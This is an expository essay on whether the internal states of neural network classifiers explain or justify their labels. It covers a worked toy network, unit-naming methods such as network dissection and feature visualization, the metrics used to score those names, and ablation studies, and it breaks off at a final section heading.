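# Whether the internal states of neural networks justify their classifications

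## How a classifier reaches a label, and what would count as explaining it

A neural network classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of classes. The program turns the input into a list of numbers, combines them in several stages to compute a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score as the label. Anyone with access to the program can read every number it computes along the way. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of such programs, ask how far those numbers explain the label. Philosophers and lawyers ask whether the numbers could also justify the label by giving someone a good reason to accept it.

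Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, illustrate the difficulty with an invented mortgage applicant called Lucie. She gives her bank her financial history and the passwords to her social media accounts, and within minutes it rejects her because her credit score is 550, which is very poor. A neural network named SmartCredit computed the score, and no human was directly involved in the decision. Lucie asks what 550 means, and the bank answers that it represents her creditworthiness. When she asks what makes it mean that, the bank shows her a diagram of the network, which has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections. It explains that training made repeated small adjustments to bring SmartCredit's outputs closer to the scores human assessors had given in millions of old cases. Finally, it lets her watch the network process her own data, a list of about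 100,000 integers that includes her number of Twitter followers, and produce 550 after millions of operations.

Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of the network, whose output begins with the number 13,483, and asks what that number shows about her. The bank replies that it shows nothing by itself, because only the network as a whole produces an assessment. She then asks whether her assessment was based on her low income, her late card payments in her early twenties, or the fact that she follows fans of French film. The bank can show her where each of these facts appears in the input, but it can tell her little about how SmartCredit weighted them.

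The bank has shown Lucie everything, but she still can't get from the numbers to a reason, and Cappelen and Dever come to doubt that examining the inside of the network could give her one. But the bank's reply about the single neuron is a general claim about neural networks, and researchers can test such claims once they make them precise.

### Units, weights and an example network

A unit, the usual technical name for an artificial neuron, is a small formula. It takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function f:

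a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f replaces every negative sum with zero and leaves positive sums alone. The result, a, is the unit's activation. Weights and activations are easy to confuse because both are numbers inside the network. A weight sets how strongly one unit's output feeds into another, and after training it stays the same for every input. An activation is what the unit produces for one input, so Lucie's 13,483 is (part of) an activation. SmartCredit's neurons each output a list of numbers, whereas a standard neuron outputs one. In convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, "unit" often means an entire feature map, the grid of activations that a single pattern detector produces as it passes over the picture.

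The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a formula then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The number of weights grows fast with the size of the network. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019), a paper on forecasting which borrowers will fail to repay, uses an example network with three inputs, four hidden units (units between input and output) and one output. Even this small network has 21 parameters, made up of 16 weights and 5 biases.

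People mean different things when they claim that an internal state accounts for a label. We can distinguish these meanings with an even smaller example, the last three hidden units (h1, h2 and h3) of a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs.

| Unit | Activation on every cat image | Activation on every dog image | Weight in the score D |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| h2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
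| h3 | 1 | 2 | −2 |

The score is D = 2·h1 + 0·h2 − 2·h3, and the label is "cat" if D is positive and "dog" otherwise.

For a cat: D = 2·3 + 0·2 − 2·1 = 4

For a dog: D = 2·1 + 0·0 − 2·2 = −2

One can read D as the cat logit minus the dog logit. With two classes, the standard conversion makes the probability of "cat" equal to 1/(1 + e^(−D)), or about 98% for the cat images and 12% for the dog images. In this example, the classifier's label always matches the true label. In a real network, no two cats would produce exactly the same activations. The example also leaves out the pixels and the earlier layers that turn them into h1, h2 and h3.

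### Four claims about an internal state

Someone who says that a unit "accounts for" the label could mean any of these:

- The unit's activation correlates with the label.
- The label is decodable from the activation: a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a network's activations, can recover it.
- The activation is a cause of the label, so that changing it changes the label.
- The activation is a reason for the label, something that counts in favour of the label being correct.

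The unit h2 passes the tests for correlation and decodability. Its activation is 2 on every cat and 0 on every dog, so a probe with the rule "cat if h2 is above 1" classifies every image correctly. Yet h2 has no effect on the label. On a cat image, D stays at 4 whether h2 is set to 0 or 1,000, because its weight is zero and it has no other path to the score. By contrast, changing h1 from 3 to 0 on a cat image lowers D from 4 to −2 and changes the label to "dog".

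Correlation and decodability seem the same when we consider only h2, but they can differ when several units carry the information jointly. Suppose two further units each output 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and the picture shows a cat exactly when the two outputs match. Neither unit correlates with the label, but a sufficiently flexible probe that takes both as input can recover it. A probe that only computes a weighted sum of the outputs can't, so decodability depends partly on the decoder. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give an example from biology in *Use and usability*, a review of how several disciplines understand representation. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but they need further processing before a simple decoder can read it out.

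Baker and colleagues distinguish four properties that an internal state may have: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, the information is in a usable format, and the system actually uses it. h2 has the first three properties but not the fourth. The task requires information about cats and dogs, and h2 carries it in a format that a single threshold can read. They say that people differ on whether to call such a state a "representation", and some of the disagreement about what networks represent may be about how to use that word.

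Although h2 has no effect on the label, it presumably tracks it so well because something in the pictures drives all three units at once. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish correlation from causation using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which sorts questions by the evidence they need. The lowest rung covers whether A correlates with B, and decodability belongs there too. The middle rung covers whether changing A changes B. The top rung covers whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the next. For example, a correlation between A and B is equally consistent with A causing B and with some third thing causing both.

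Lucie's question is about her own case, so it belongs on the top rung. Joshi and colleagues regard most claims on that rung about large language models as unverifiable without controlled supervision. Such claims are easier to check in the cat and dog network, because anyone can rerun the same image with one activation changed and see the result.

Even there, a causal claim needs careful wording. Raising h3 from 1 to 2 on a cat image lowers D from 4 to 2, which halves the score but leaves the label as "cat". Lowering h3 from 2 to 0 on a dog image raises D from −2 to 2, which changes the label to "cat". The claim "h3 causes the label" is too loose to be true or false until someone specifies which inputs it covers, how large the change in h3 is, and whether the effect is on the label or the score.

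A well-stated causal claim can still explain little. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role, which is the operation a state performs. If h1 can flip the label, it is causally relevant, but quite different operations could produce the same flip. Hu and colleagues want researchers to state the operation they have in mind and then derive what should change, and what should stay the same, if they are right.

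Suppose h1 responds to pointed ears. Then an activation of 3 indicates something about the animal that is evidence for "cat". Suppose instead that h1 responds to sofas, because the cats in the training photographs were usually lying on them. The activations, the final weights, the value of D and the effect of setting h1 to zero are all the same as before. But the sofa is a much worse reason for the label, and it fails altogether on a photograph of a dog on a sofa.

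Causes and reasons are also less closely related than the list of four claims might suggest. An observer who knows only that h2 is 2 for an image has excellent evidence that the image shows a cat, given how h2 has behaved so far. So h2 can give the observer a reason to believe the label even though it played no part in producing it.

### Explanation and justification

To explain a label is to describe what produced it, while to justify it is to give a reason to believe that the label is correct or that a decision based on it is acceptable. For a cat image, "h1 was 3 and h3 was 1, so D came to 4" explains at least the final step. "It has pointed ears and a cat's muzzle" would justify the label, whether or not anything in the network responds to muzzles.

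Similarly, Miller (2017) says in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that a justification explains why a decision is good, but does not necessarily aim to describe how it was reached. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, give the example of a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. One can justify the stop as lawful and safe without describing the mechanism that turned the camera image into braking.

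Philosophers had made a similar distinction for human action long before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from the reasons that motivate a person and from those that only explain what the person did. For example, a government may have a good reason to tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, but pass it because a few ministers hold stock in a low-sugar competitor. The entry covers reasons for action, not reasons for belief, so it fits a bank's refusal of a mortgage, which is an action, better than the label "cat", which is closer to a belief about a picture.

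Some writers think justification is what we should ask for in law. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) points out that nobody expects a judge to report the neural firing patterns behind a verdict. A judge gives the facts, the relevant provisions and an argument that connects them, and Górski wants banks to do the same for people they turn down. Górski thinks formulas and the numerical values of weights are useless to an applicant.

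The drinks tax shows a weakness in the comparison, because a reason that favours a decision may not be the reason it was made. Lucie's bank could write her a well-reasoned letter about her low income even if her taste in French film caused SmartCredit's decision. If the bank had known that, it might not have wanted to defend the refusal. To find out whether the letter gives the actual reason, someone has to explain how the decision was made, and so has to examine the network.

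### What access to the weights leaves open

The weights are what people most often ask to see in a network, but they don't by themselves determine whether a unit's activation correlates with a label, because that also depends on the inputs. In the example network, h2 could be high on dogs and low on cats while the weights stayed at 2, 0 and −2. Checking this requires running the classifier on pictures. Testing decodability also requires labelled pictures, as well as a choice of probe.

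Causation is the nearest to an exception. The zero beside h2 in the formula for D is enough to show that h2 has no effect, because h2 is one step from the score and has no other route to it. But a neuron in the middle of SmartCredit feeds 128 others, each of which feeds 128 more, so 16,384 paths lead from it to the layer two steps on. Some will push the score up and others down, and because the units are non-linear, the balance can differ from one applicant to the next. Someone who has all the weights can compute the effect of any particular change for any particular applicant, but they have to choose the change and do the computation, not just read the weights.

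A network whose h1 responds to ears would differ in its earlier layers from one whose h1 responds to sofas, and tests on new pictures could tell the two apart. Ears are a better reason than sofas for labelling an animal a cat because of facts about cats, not facts about the network. Similarly, whether following fans of French film should count against a borrower is a question about credit and fairness, which tracing all 150,000 connections would not answer.

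European law takes a similar view of raw disclosure. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a real case much like Lucie's. A mobile telephone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit automatically. The court held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* interprets the ruling to mean that even a detailed step-by-step account of the procedure would be insufficient.

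The court instead suggested telling customers how far different personal data would have led to a different result. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) includes a similar question among those an explanation should be able to answer: would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? This is also a causal question, but about the inputs rather than the units. A customer who learns that a higher income would have reversed the refusal knows one of its causes and can start to argue about whether that cause was a good reason.

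## Naming a unit by what activates it

A researcher can find out whether h1 responds to ears or to sofas by running thousands of pictures through the classifier and looking at the ones that activate h1 most. A unit that responds mainly to pictures containing beds gets a name such as "bed detector". Researchers choose these names in several ways, from using a one-line formula to asking a language model, but they disagree about how to tell a good name from a bad one.

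### Selectivity for a class

The simplest name for a unit is the class that activates it most. The class selectivity index measures how well that name fits. It compares the unit's average activation on its preferred class, μmax, with its average activation on all the other classes, μothers:

selectivity = (μmax − μothers) / (μmax + μothers)

As long as activations are never negative, the index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. In the example network, h1 and h2 prefer cats and h3 prefers dogs:

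For h1: (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5

For h2: (2 − 0) / (2 + 0) = 1

For h3: (2 − 1) / (2 + 1) ≈ 0.33

The most selective unit, h2, has no effect on the label. Selectivity may be a poor guide to importance in real networks too. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that removing class-selective units did not appear to harm overall accuracy more than removing other units.

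A unit can also have a high index when it prefers two classes. Suppose a unit in a network with 1,000 classes has an average activation of 3 on two of them and 0 on the rest. Then μothers is 3/999 and the index is 0.998, almost the same as for a unit with a single preferred class. The index also only covers classes, so h1 counts as a cat unit whether it responds to ears or to sofas.

Similar measures can cover concepts that are not classes. Neuroscientists use the term "grandmother cell" for a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one thing, such as a person's grandmother. Knauer and Rodner (*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, 2026) looked for such cells in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it the records of hospital emergency patients and used diagnoses as the concepts. Their selectivity score is roughly a neuron's association with one diagnosis divided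 by its total association with all of them. They picked the best pair of neuron and diagnosis for each of four prediction tasks. The association was statistically significant in only two tasks, and no neuron scored above 0.73, so they found no grandmother cells.

In a follow-up, *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) shuffled the diagnoses among the patients to see how strong a link chance alone would produce. Fewer than 1% of neurons had a link that exceeded chance in both strength and selectivity. Transport accidents and congenital malformations, which had stood out in the earlier work, were no longer among the best matches, though the researchers had also changed the version of TabPFN and the scoring formula. They warn that a shorter list of concepts tends to produce higher selectivity, because fewer concepts share the total. A selectivity score of 0.7 is therefore hard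 to interpret without seeing the list.

### Network dissection

A network that sorts photographs into bedrooms, kitchens and airports would benefit from detecting beds, even if nobody ever told it which pixels were beds. Network dissection is a method for finding units that do this. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection of pictures with names attached to individual pixels. One pixel might have the names "cat", "leg" and "black". The collection covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. They then took each unit, which here means a whole feature map, through four steps:

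1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the level that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed, and mark the regions of each picture where the unit is above it.
3. For each concept, measure how far the marked regions overlap with the pixels that have the concept's name.
4. Name the unit after the concept with the largest overlap, provided that the overlap is above 4%.

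The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU). If M is the set of pixels marked for the unit and L is the set of pixels with the concept's name, across all the pictures, then

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Suppose a unit's marked regions contain 100,000 pixels, beds take up 300,000, and the two overlap in 60,000. Then the IoU is 60,000/340,000, or about 18%. If no other concept scores higher, the unit is a bed detector.

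In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a revised version of the method to a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used a second network to label the pixels with any of 1,825 concepts, and marked the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 93 concepts: 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. More than 93 units passed the 4% threshold, because each unit keeps only one name and some concepts, such as "airplane" and "head", had several units.

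That threshold is low. If a unit's marked regions and a concept take up the same number of pixels, an overlap of about 8% of each is enough. The threshold is still well above chance, since a unit that marked 1% of all pixels at random would score at most about 1% on any concept. It is also harder to meet for some concepts than others. A unit that marks only 1% of all pixels can't reach 4% on a concept that fills more than a quarter of them, even if every pixel it marks belongs to the concept.

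Bau and colleagues labeled unit 150 "airplane", although its IoU with that concept was only 9%. The network's classes included scenes such as "airfield" and "runway", but not airplanes. They tested the unit on photographs from ImageNet, a separate collection sorted by object. A threshold on the unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The label therefore also fit new photographs, though the unit was far from perfect at detecting airplanes.

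To test whether people agree with the names, Bau and colleagues (2017) showed raters the 15 image regions that most activated each unit of AlexNet, an older image network, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted a human-written description for 194 of the 256 units. For these units, they accepted 71% of the names from network dissection, compared with 91% of the names people had written. In the first layer, the figures were only 37% and 82%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the paper, reports that raters accepted 86% of the scene names in the last layer but only 39% of the texture names. Network dissection's names did worse than people's partly because a unit that responds to something missing from the method's list of concepts can only get a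 second-best name or none.

Bau and colleagues tested whether units match concepts only because there are more than a thousand concepts to choose from. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those units. The mixtures carry exactly the same information, and a network can classify equally well with them, but they matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. So the names do reflect something about the individual units, beyond the information the layer carries.

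### Feature visualization

Feature visualization doesn't require a list of concepts. Researchers start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the unit's activation. This produces a synthetic image that activates the unit very strongly, and a person decides what it shows. The basic procedure produces images that look like noise, so researchers add constraints to make them easier to read.

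Synthetic images are appealing because they should contain only what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to feathers, the photographs that activate it most strongly will mainly show birds, so they will also contain beaks, claws and sky. Someone looking at the photographs can't tell which of these features the unit responds to.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether the synthetic images help people predict what a unit will do. Participants saw reference images for a unit, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. There were 10 participants in one experiment and 23 in another. With synthetic reference images, they chose correctly 82% of the time. With ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit, which the researchers had included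 only as a baseline, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered faster. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Experts did no better than lay people.

Synthetic images had no clear advantage over photographs even on a harder task that should have suited them best, which was to judge exactly which part of a picture matters to a unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They showed 323 people online two copies of one photograph, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different place, and asked which copy still activated the unit more. Participants were right 68% of the time with synthetic images as a reference and 67% with photographs. They were right 60% of the time with no reference images at all, presumably because they could often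 guess correctly by choosing the copy that left the main object visible.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the original kind of test on a much larger scale, with 767 units from nine networks and more than 130,000 responses. People who saw photographs were right about 80% of the time, and the newest networks were no easier to understand than one from almost a decade earlier.

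All of these tests used pictures that activate a unit extremely strongly or hardly at all. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also tried less extreme pictures, starting with ones that activate a unit more strongly than 99% of pictures do. Even at that level, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic reference images it fell almost to chance. People seem to have learned what the most extreme pictures have in common but little about how the unit behaves otherwise. It seems less likely that the strongest activations have a different cause from the rest, because the activations plotted for a sample of units tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top.

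Synthetic images can also mislead completely. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered a network so that its visualizations showed patterns of their choice, including the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This is possible because synthetic images look so unlike photographs that a network can process the two differently. Few people would have a reason to tamper with a network in this way, although a company that wanted to pass an audit might. More worryingly, Geirhos and colleagues found that even normal networks process visualizations very differently from photographs. They also proved that feature visualization is only guaranteed to be reliable for an extremely small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general.

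### Concept induction

Concept induction, a method from Dalal, Hitzler and colleagues, uses both the pictures that activate a unit and those that don't, and ends with a statistical test. Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler repeated the method in *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets* (2025), training a new network on each of five sets of scene photographs. For each of the 64 neurons in a late layer, they collected the pictures that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. A reasoning program then searched a hierarchy of concepts derived from Wikipedia for concepts that fit the first group but not the second.

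They treated each proposed name as a hypothesis and tested it on new images. They downloaded 100 images from the web for each name and kept the name only if at least 80% of those they tested activated the neuron. They also ran a Mann–Whitney U test on images they had held back. This test ranks all the activations by size and checks whether those for the named concept rank higher than expected by chance. They accepted a name if the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, was below 0.05.

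The five sets produced 15, 17, 15, 19 and 7 confirmed names, compared with 19 in the original study. The lowest number came from the set with the most kinds of scene. In every case, most of the 64 neurons had no confirmed name. The names also depend on the training run. A neuron named "skyscraper" in the original study was named "bus" when the researchers retrained the same type of network on the same pictures.

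A proposed name also has to be checked against pictures of other things, as neuron 13 shows. Its proposed name was "counter and bulletin board", and 97.5% of pictures of those things activated it, but so did 96.9% of pictures of other things, and the name failed the statistical test.

A neuron can pass the test, however, even if its name is wrong for most of the pictures that activate it. Neuron 37 passed with the name "hill", with a p-value of about 0.00005. In the final test it activated on 90% of hill pictures and 40% of the others. Suppose that 10 pictures in every 1,000 show a hill. The neuron would activate on 9 of these and on about 400 of the remaining 990, so only about 2% of the pictures that activated it would show a hill. Its strongest activations may be more specific than that, but the test establishes only that hills tend to activate the neuron more than other things do.

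### Names from language models

Researchers now often have a language model name the units. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.5 received the 25 shop items that most activated each unit of a recommendation system and gave the unit a name such as "Jewelry". It had instructions to answer "No clear concept" only if it could not find any stable broad theme, so most units are likely to get a name whether or not one is justified.

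This approach can name thousands of units, which is too many to check by hand. *Circuit Insights* (2025) groups the automated checks into four families. A language model can use the name to predict the unit's activations, judge whether a given text fits the name, or write new texts that should activate the unit. Researchers can also measure how much the unit influences the network's output, which is separate from what activates it.

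In the best-known example of prediction, from Bills and colleagues in 2023, a language model reads the name and guesses how strongly the unit will respond to each piece of a text. The score is the correlation between these guesses and the true activations. *Circuit Insights* notes that scores of this kind take little compute but miss many of the ways a description can be wrong.

The instructions for comparing descriptions can favor ones that are too broad. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a language model compares two descriptions of a neuron against a text that strongly activates the neuron. The prompt includes an instruction not to penalize a description for covering themes absent from that text. This is reasonable for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. But it also means that a description can list many themes with little risk of a penalty,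 since the comparison includes no text that leaves the neuron inactive.

### Testing the tests

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examine the scoring methods. Their example is a unit that activates only on pets. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the unit activates on the first three. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the name. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the name that activate the unit. IoU here counts whole pictures instead of pixels.

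| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a unit activates only on pets, and on all of them, "animal" is too broad a name for it but has the same recall as "pet", while "dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have the same precision as "pet". Of the three measures, only intersection over union (IoU) is highest for "pet" alone.

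Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. For each unit, they took a known or best-matching concept and a list of the inputs that contain it. The missing labels test deletes about half of the entries at random, which imitates a name that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, which imitates a name that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. They applied 18 scores to real units from image and language networks and to idealized units, and required each score to fall for more than 90% of units in every test.

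Only five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), IoU, and AUPRC, which measures the trade-off between precision and recall across all thresholds. Recall did not fall for any unit in the extra labels test, and precision fell for fewer than half of the real units in the missing labels test. Most of the failures came from units that activate rarely. Suppose a unit activates on 1 picture in 1,000 and a name fits that picture and one other. The name is twice as broad as it should be, but it is correct for 999 of the 1,000 pictures, so the mistake barely lowers plain accuracy.

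These results count against some common practices. Showing people the strongest activations and asking whether a name fits, as Bau and colleagues did with AlexNet, amounts to measuring recall. Bills and colleagues used correlation, which passes both tests, but they calculated it on a sample that mixed top activations with random ones. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled half their inputs from the top 0.2% of activations, the correlation fell for only 60% of real units in the extra labels test. They also compared these measures on units whose correct names they knew, such as the output units for each class. On a scale where 1 means every correct name outscores every incorrect one, correlation reached 0.88 over a representative sample and 0.66 over the mixed sample, about the same as recall.

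*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses F1, one of the five scores that passed. A language model describes a unit from at most five of the examples that activate it most strongly, and the researchers then test the description on other activating examples and random non-activating ones. But if this kind of sampling makes correlation unreliable, it may well make F1 unreliable too.

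### The strongest activations and the rest

A name can fit a unit's strongest activations without fitting its full range of activations. Zhou and colleagues saw this with random mixtures of units. The pictures that most activated one of their "head" detectors looked very consistent, but its IoU over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single unit. In the example network, "cat" describes the pictures on which h1 reaches 3, but it doesn't explain why h1 is 1 on dogs when h2 is 0. If h1 were 0 on dogs, the score D would be −4 instead of −2.

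Testing both ends of the range is an improvement. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Letting the neural code speak*, using computer models of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. For each neuron, they wrote one description of what activates it and another of what suppresses it, then generated new images from both. In V4, an intermediate visual area, images from the activating descriptions drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, and images from the suppressing descriptions drove 97.6% below the 5th. Random images did either only about 10% of the time. These results are impressive, but they don't cover the 90% of responses in between, where people did badly in the feature visualization tests.

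Oikarinen and colleagues point out that tests with generated images also favour names that are too narrow. A researcher who generates pictures of dogs knows that they fit the name "dog", but not what else the name should cover. A unit that responds to all pets would respond strongly to the generated dogs, so "dog" would score well. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) combines two scores based on generated images with a third based on real ones. For the third, a separate model estimates how strongly each real picture fits the name, and the researchers correlate these estimates with the unit's activations. This score comes closest to testing the whole range, provided that the pictures are representative and the estimates are good.

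A perfect score for a name shows only that the unit's activation and the concept occur together in the tested pictures. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a name that performs well may fail when the data change. The name "cat" could fail in this way if h1 is actually a sofa detector. Covering part of a picture or generating a new one gives stronger evidence, because it shows that changing the picture changes the activation. But it can't show that the activation affects the label. The name "cat detector" fits h2 perfectly, yet changing h2's activation doesn't change the label.

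## Removing units and measuring the damage

Researchers often test whether a unit affects the label by switching it off and running the classifier again. This technique, called ablation, fixes the unit's activation at a constant value, usually zero, for every input and leaves the rest of the network alone. Researchers then use the fall in accuracy to measure how much the network depends on the unit.

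### Ablation in the example network

Suppose we test the cat and dog network on equal numbers of cats and dogs, and set one unit at a time to zero.

| Unit removed | D for a cat | D for a dog | Cats labelled correctly | Dogs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | −2 | all | all |
| h2 | 4 | −2 | all | all |
| h1 | −2 | −4 | none | all |
| h3 | 6 | 2 | all | none |

Removing h2, the most selective unit, changes nothing. Removing h1 makes the network classify every cat as a dog, and removing h3, the least selective unit, makes it classify every dog as a cat. Overall accuracy falls from 100% to 50% in both cases, but that figure doesn't show that all the errors are in one class.

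Now replace h1 with two copies, h1a and h1b. Each has the same activations as h1, but a weight of 1 instead of 2:

D = h1a + h1b − 2·h3

Every picture gets the same score as before. Without h1a, D is 3 − 2 = 1 for a cat and 1 − 4 = −3 for a dog, so no label changes. The same is true without h1b. Without both, D is −2 for a cat, and every cat is labeled a dog. Someone who removed units one at a time and counted the wrong labels would conclude that neither copy mattered. Measuring D helps a little, because it falls from 4 to 1 for a cat when one copy is removed. But with ten copies at a weight of 0.2 each, removing one would lower D only to 3.4.

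### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Removing h2 is harmless because we gave it a weight of zero, so the example can't show how often selective units are unimportant in practice. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested this in a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They set each unit to zero, measured how much the network's error on test pictures rose, and compared that rise with the unit's class selectivity.

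Spearman's rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10. The correlation would be 1 if removing more selective units always did more damage, 0 if there were no relationship, and −1 if removing them always did less. Most of the negative correlation in CIFAR-10 came from the early layers, while later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others. Using mutual information instead of selectivity, which can also be high for units that distinguish several classes, gave similar results.

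Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may harm performance, and that studying them may be a misleading way to understand a network. Their evidence for harm was indirect. They found that batch normalization, a training technique that usually improves accuracy, lowers selectivity, but the technique also changes many other things about a network.

They also found that networks differ in how much they depend on single units. Networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, lost accuracy faster than normal networks as the researchers removed more units at random. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new pictures withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst.

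### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy does not reflect most of the damage. They set units to zero in a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom".

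Every class had the same number of test pictures, so the overall drop is the average of the drops in the 365 classes. A loss of 23 points in one class adds 23/365, or about 0.06 points, to the overall drop.

Other units behaved like the bed unit. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed individually, but none lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. With 365 classes, one might look badly damaged by chance, so the researchers also removed random mixtures of units as a control. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy in the control.

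Zhou, Sun and colleagues confirmed the earlier result for overall accuracy, which fell, if anything, more when they removed less selective units. But for the class that each removal hurt most, removing more selective units did more damage. Both results can hold because a selective unit may matter a great deal to two or three of the 365 classes and not at all to the rest, while a less selective unit may help a little with many classes.

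Selectivity is still only a rough guide to which class is harmed by removing a unit. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the harmed class from a unit's selectivity for each class. On units from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random.

The 23 points are much more informative than the 0.2 about why a photograph got the label "youth hostel", but they are still an average over the class. To find out whether the bed unit affected the label of one particular photograph, one has to remove the unit and run that photograph through the network again.

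### Removing units in groups

The two copies of h1 show why it can help to remove several units together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues did this with a greedy search. For each class, they repeatedly removed whichever remaining unit's removal lowered accuracy on that class most. Removing five units lowered accuracy on a class by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units made a negligible difference. Average accuracy was only about 50% before any removals, so losing ten of the layer's 256 units could ruin the network's performance on a class.

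*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an audio network. Switching off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected how well the network recognised musical genres, while switching off random neurons had no effect.

Removing units in groups can also change whether selectivity appears useful. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a study by Amjad and colleagues, who found that selective units were no more important than others when removed one at a time. When they removed units cumulatively, the results suggested that selectivity was mildly beneficial. Redundancy could explain the difference, because removing a unit has little effect if a copy of it remains.

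Training can produce this redundancy. Dropout, a common technique, switches off a random share of the units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network could become robust to this by copying the same information to several units. In their tests, networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share that dropout had switched off. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that adding dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer greatly reduced the damage from removing any one of its units, even for the class most affected. So removing a unit may have little effect because of how the network was trained, even if the unit's information is important.

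Large ablations can be ambiguous as well. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues repeatedly removed a random half of the units in a layer of a small digit classifier. Accuracy fell most for sevens and least for threes. The network may have used fewer units for threes or stored them more redundantly, and the ablations couldn't show which. Meyes and colleagues concluded that neither the size of a unit's activation, nor its selectivity, nor the damage from removing it is enough by itself to show the unit's importance.

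### Training networks without selective units

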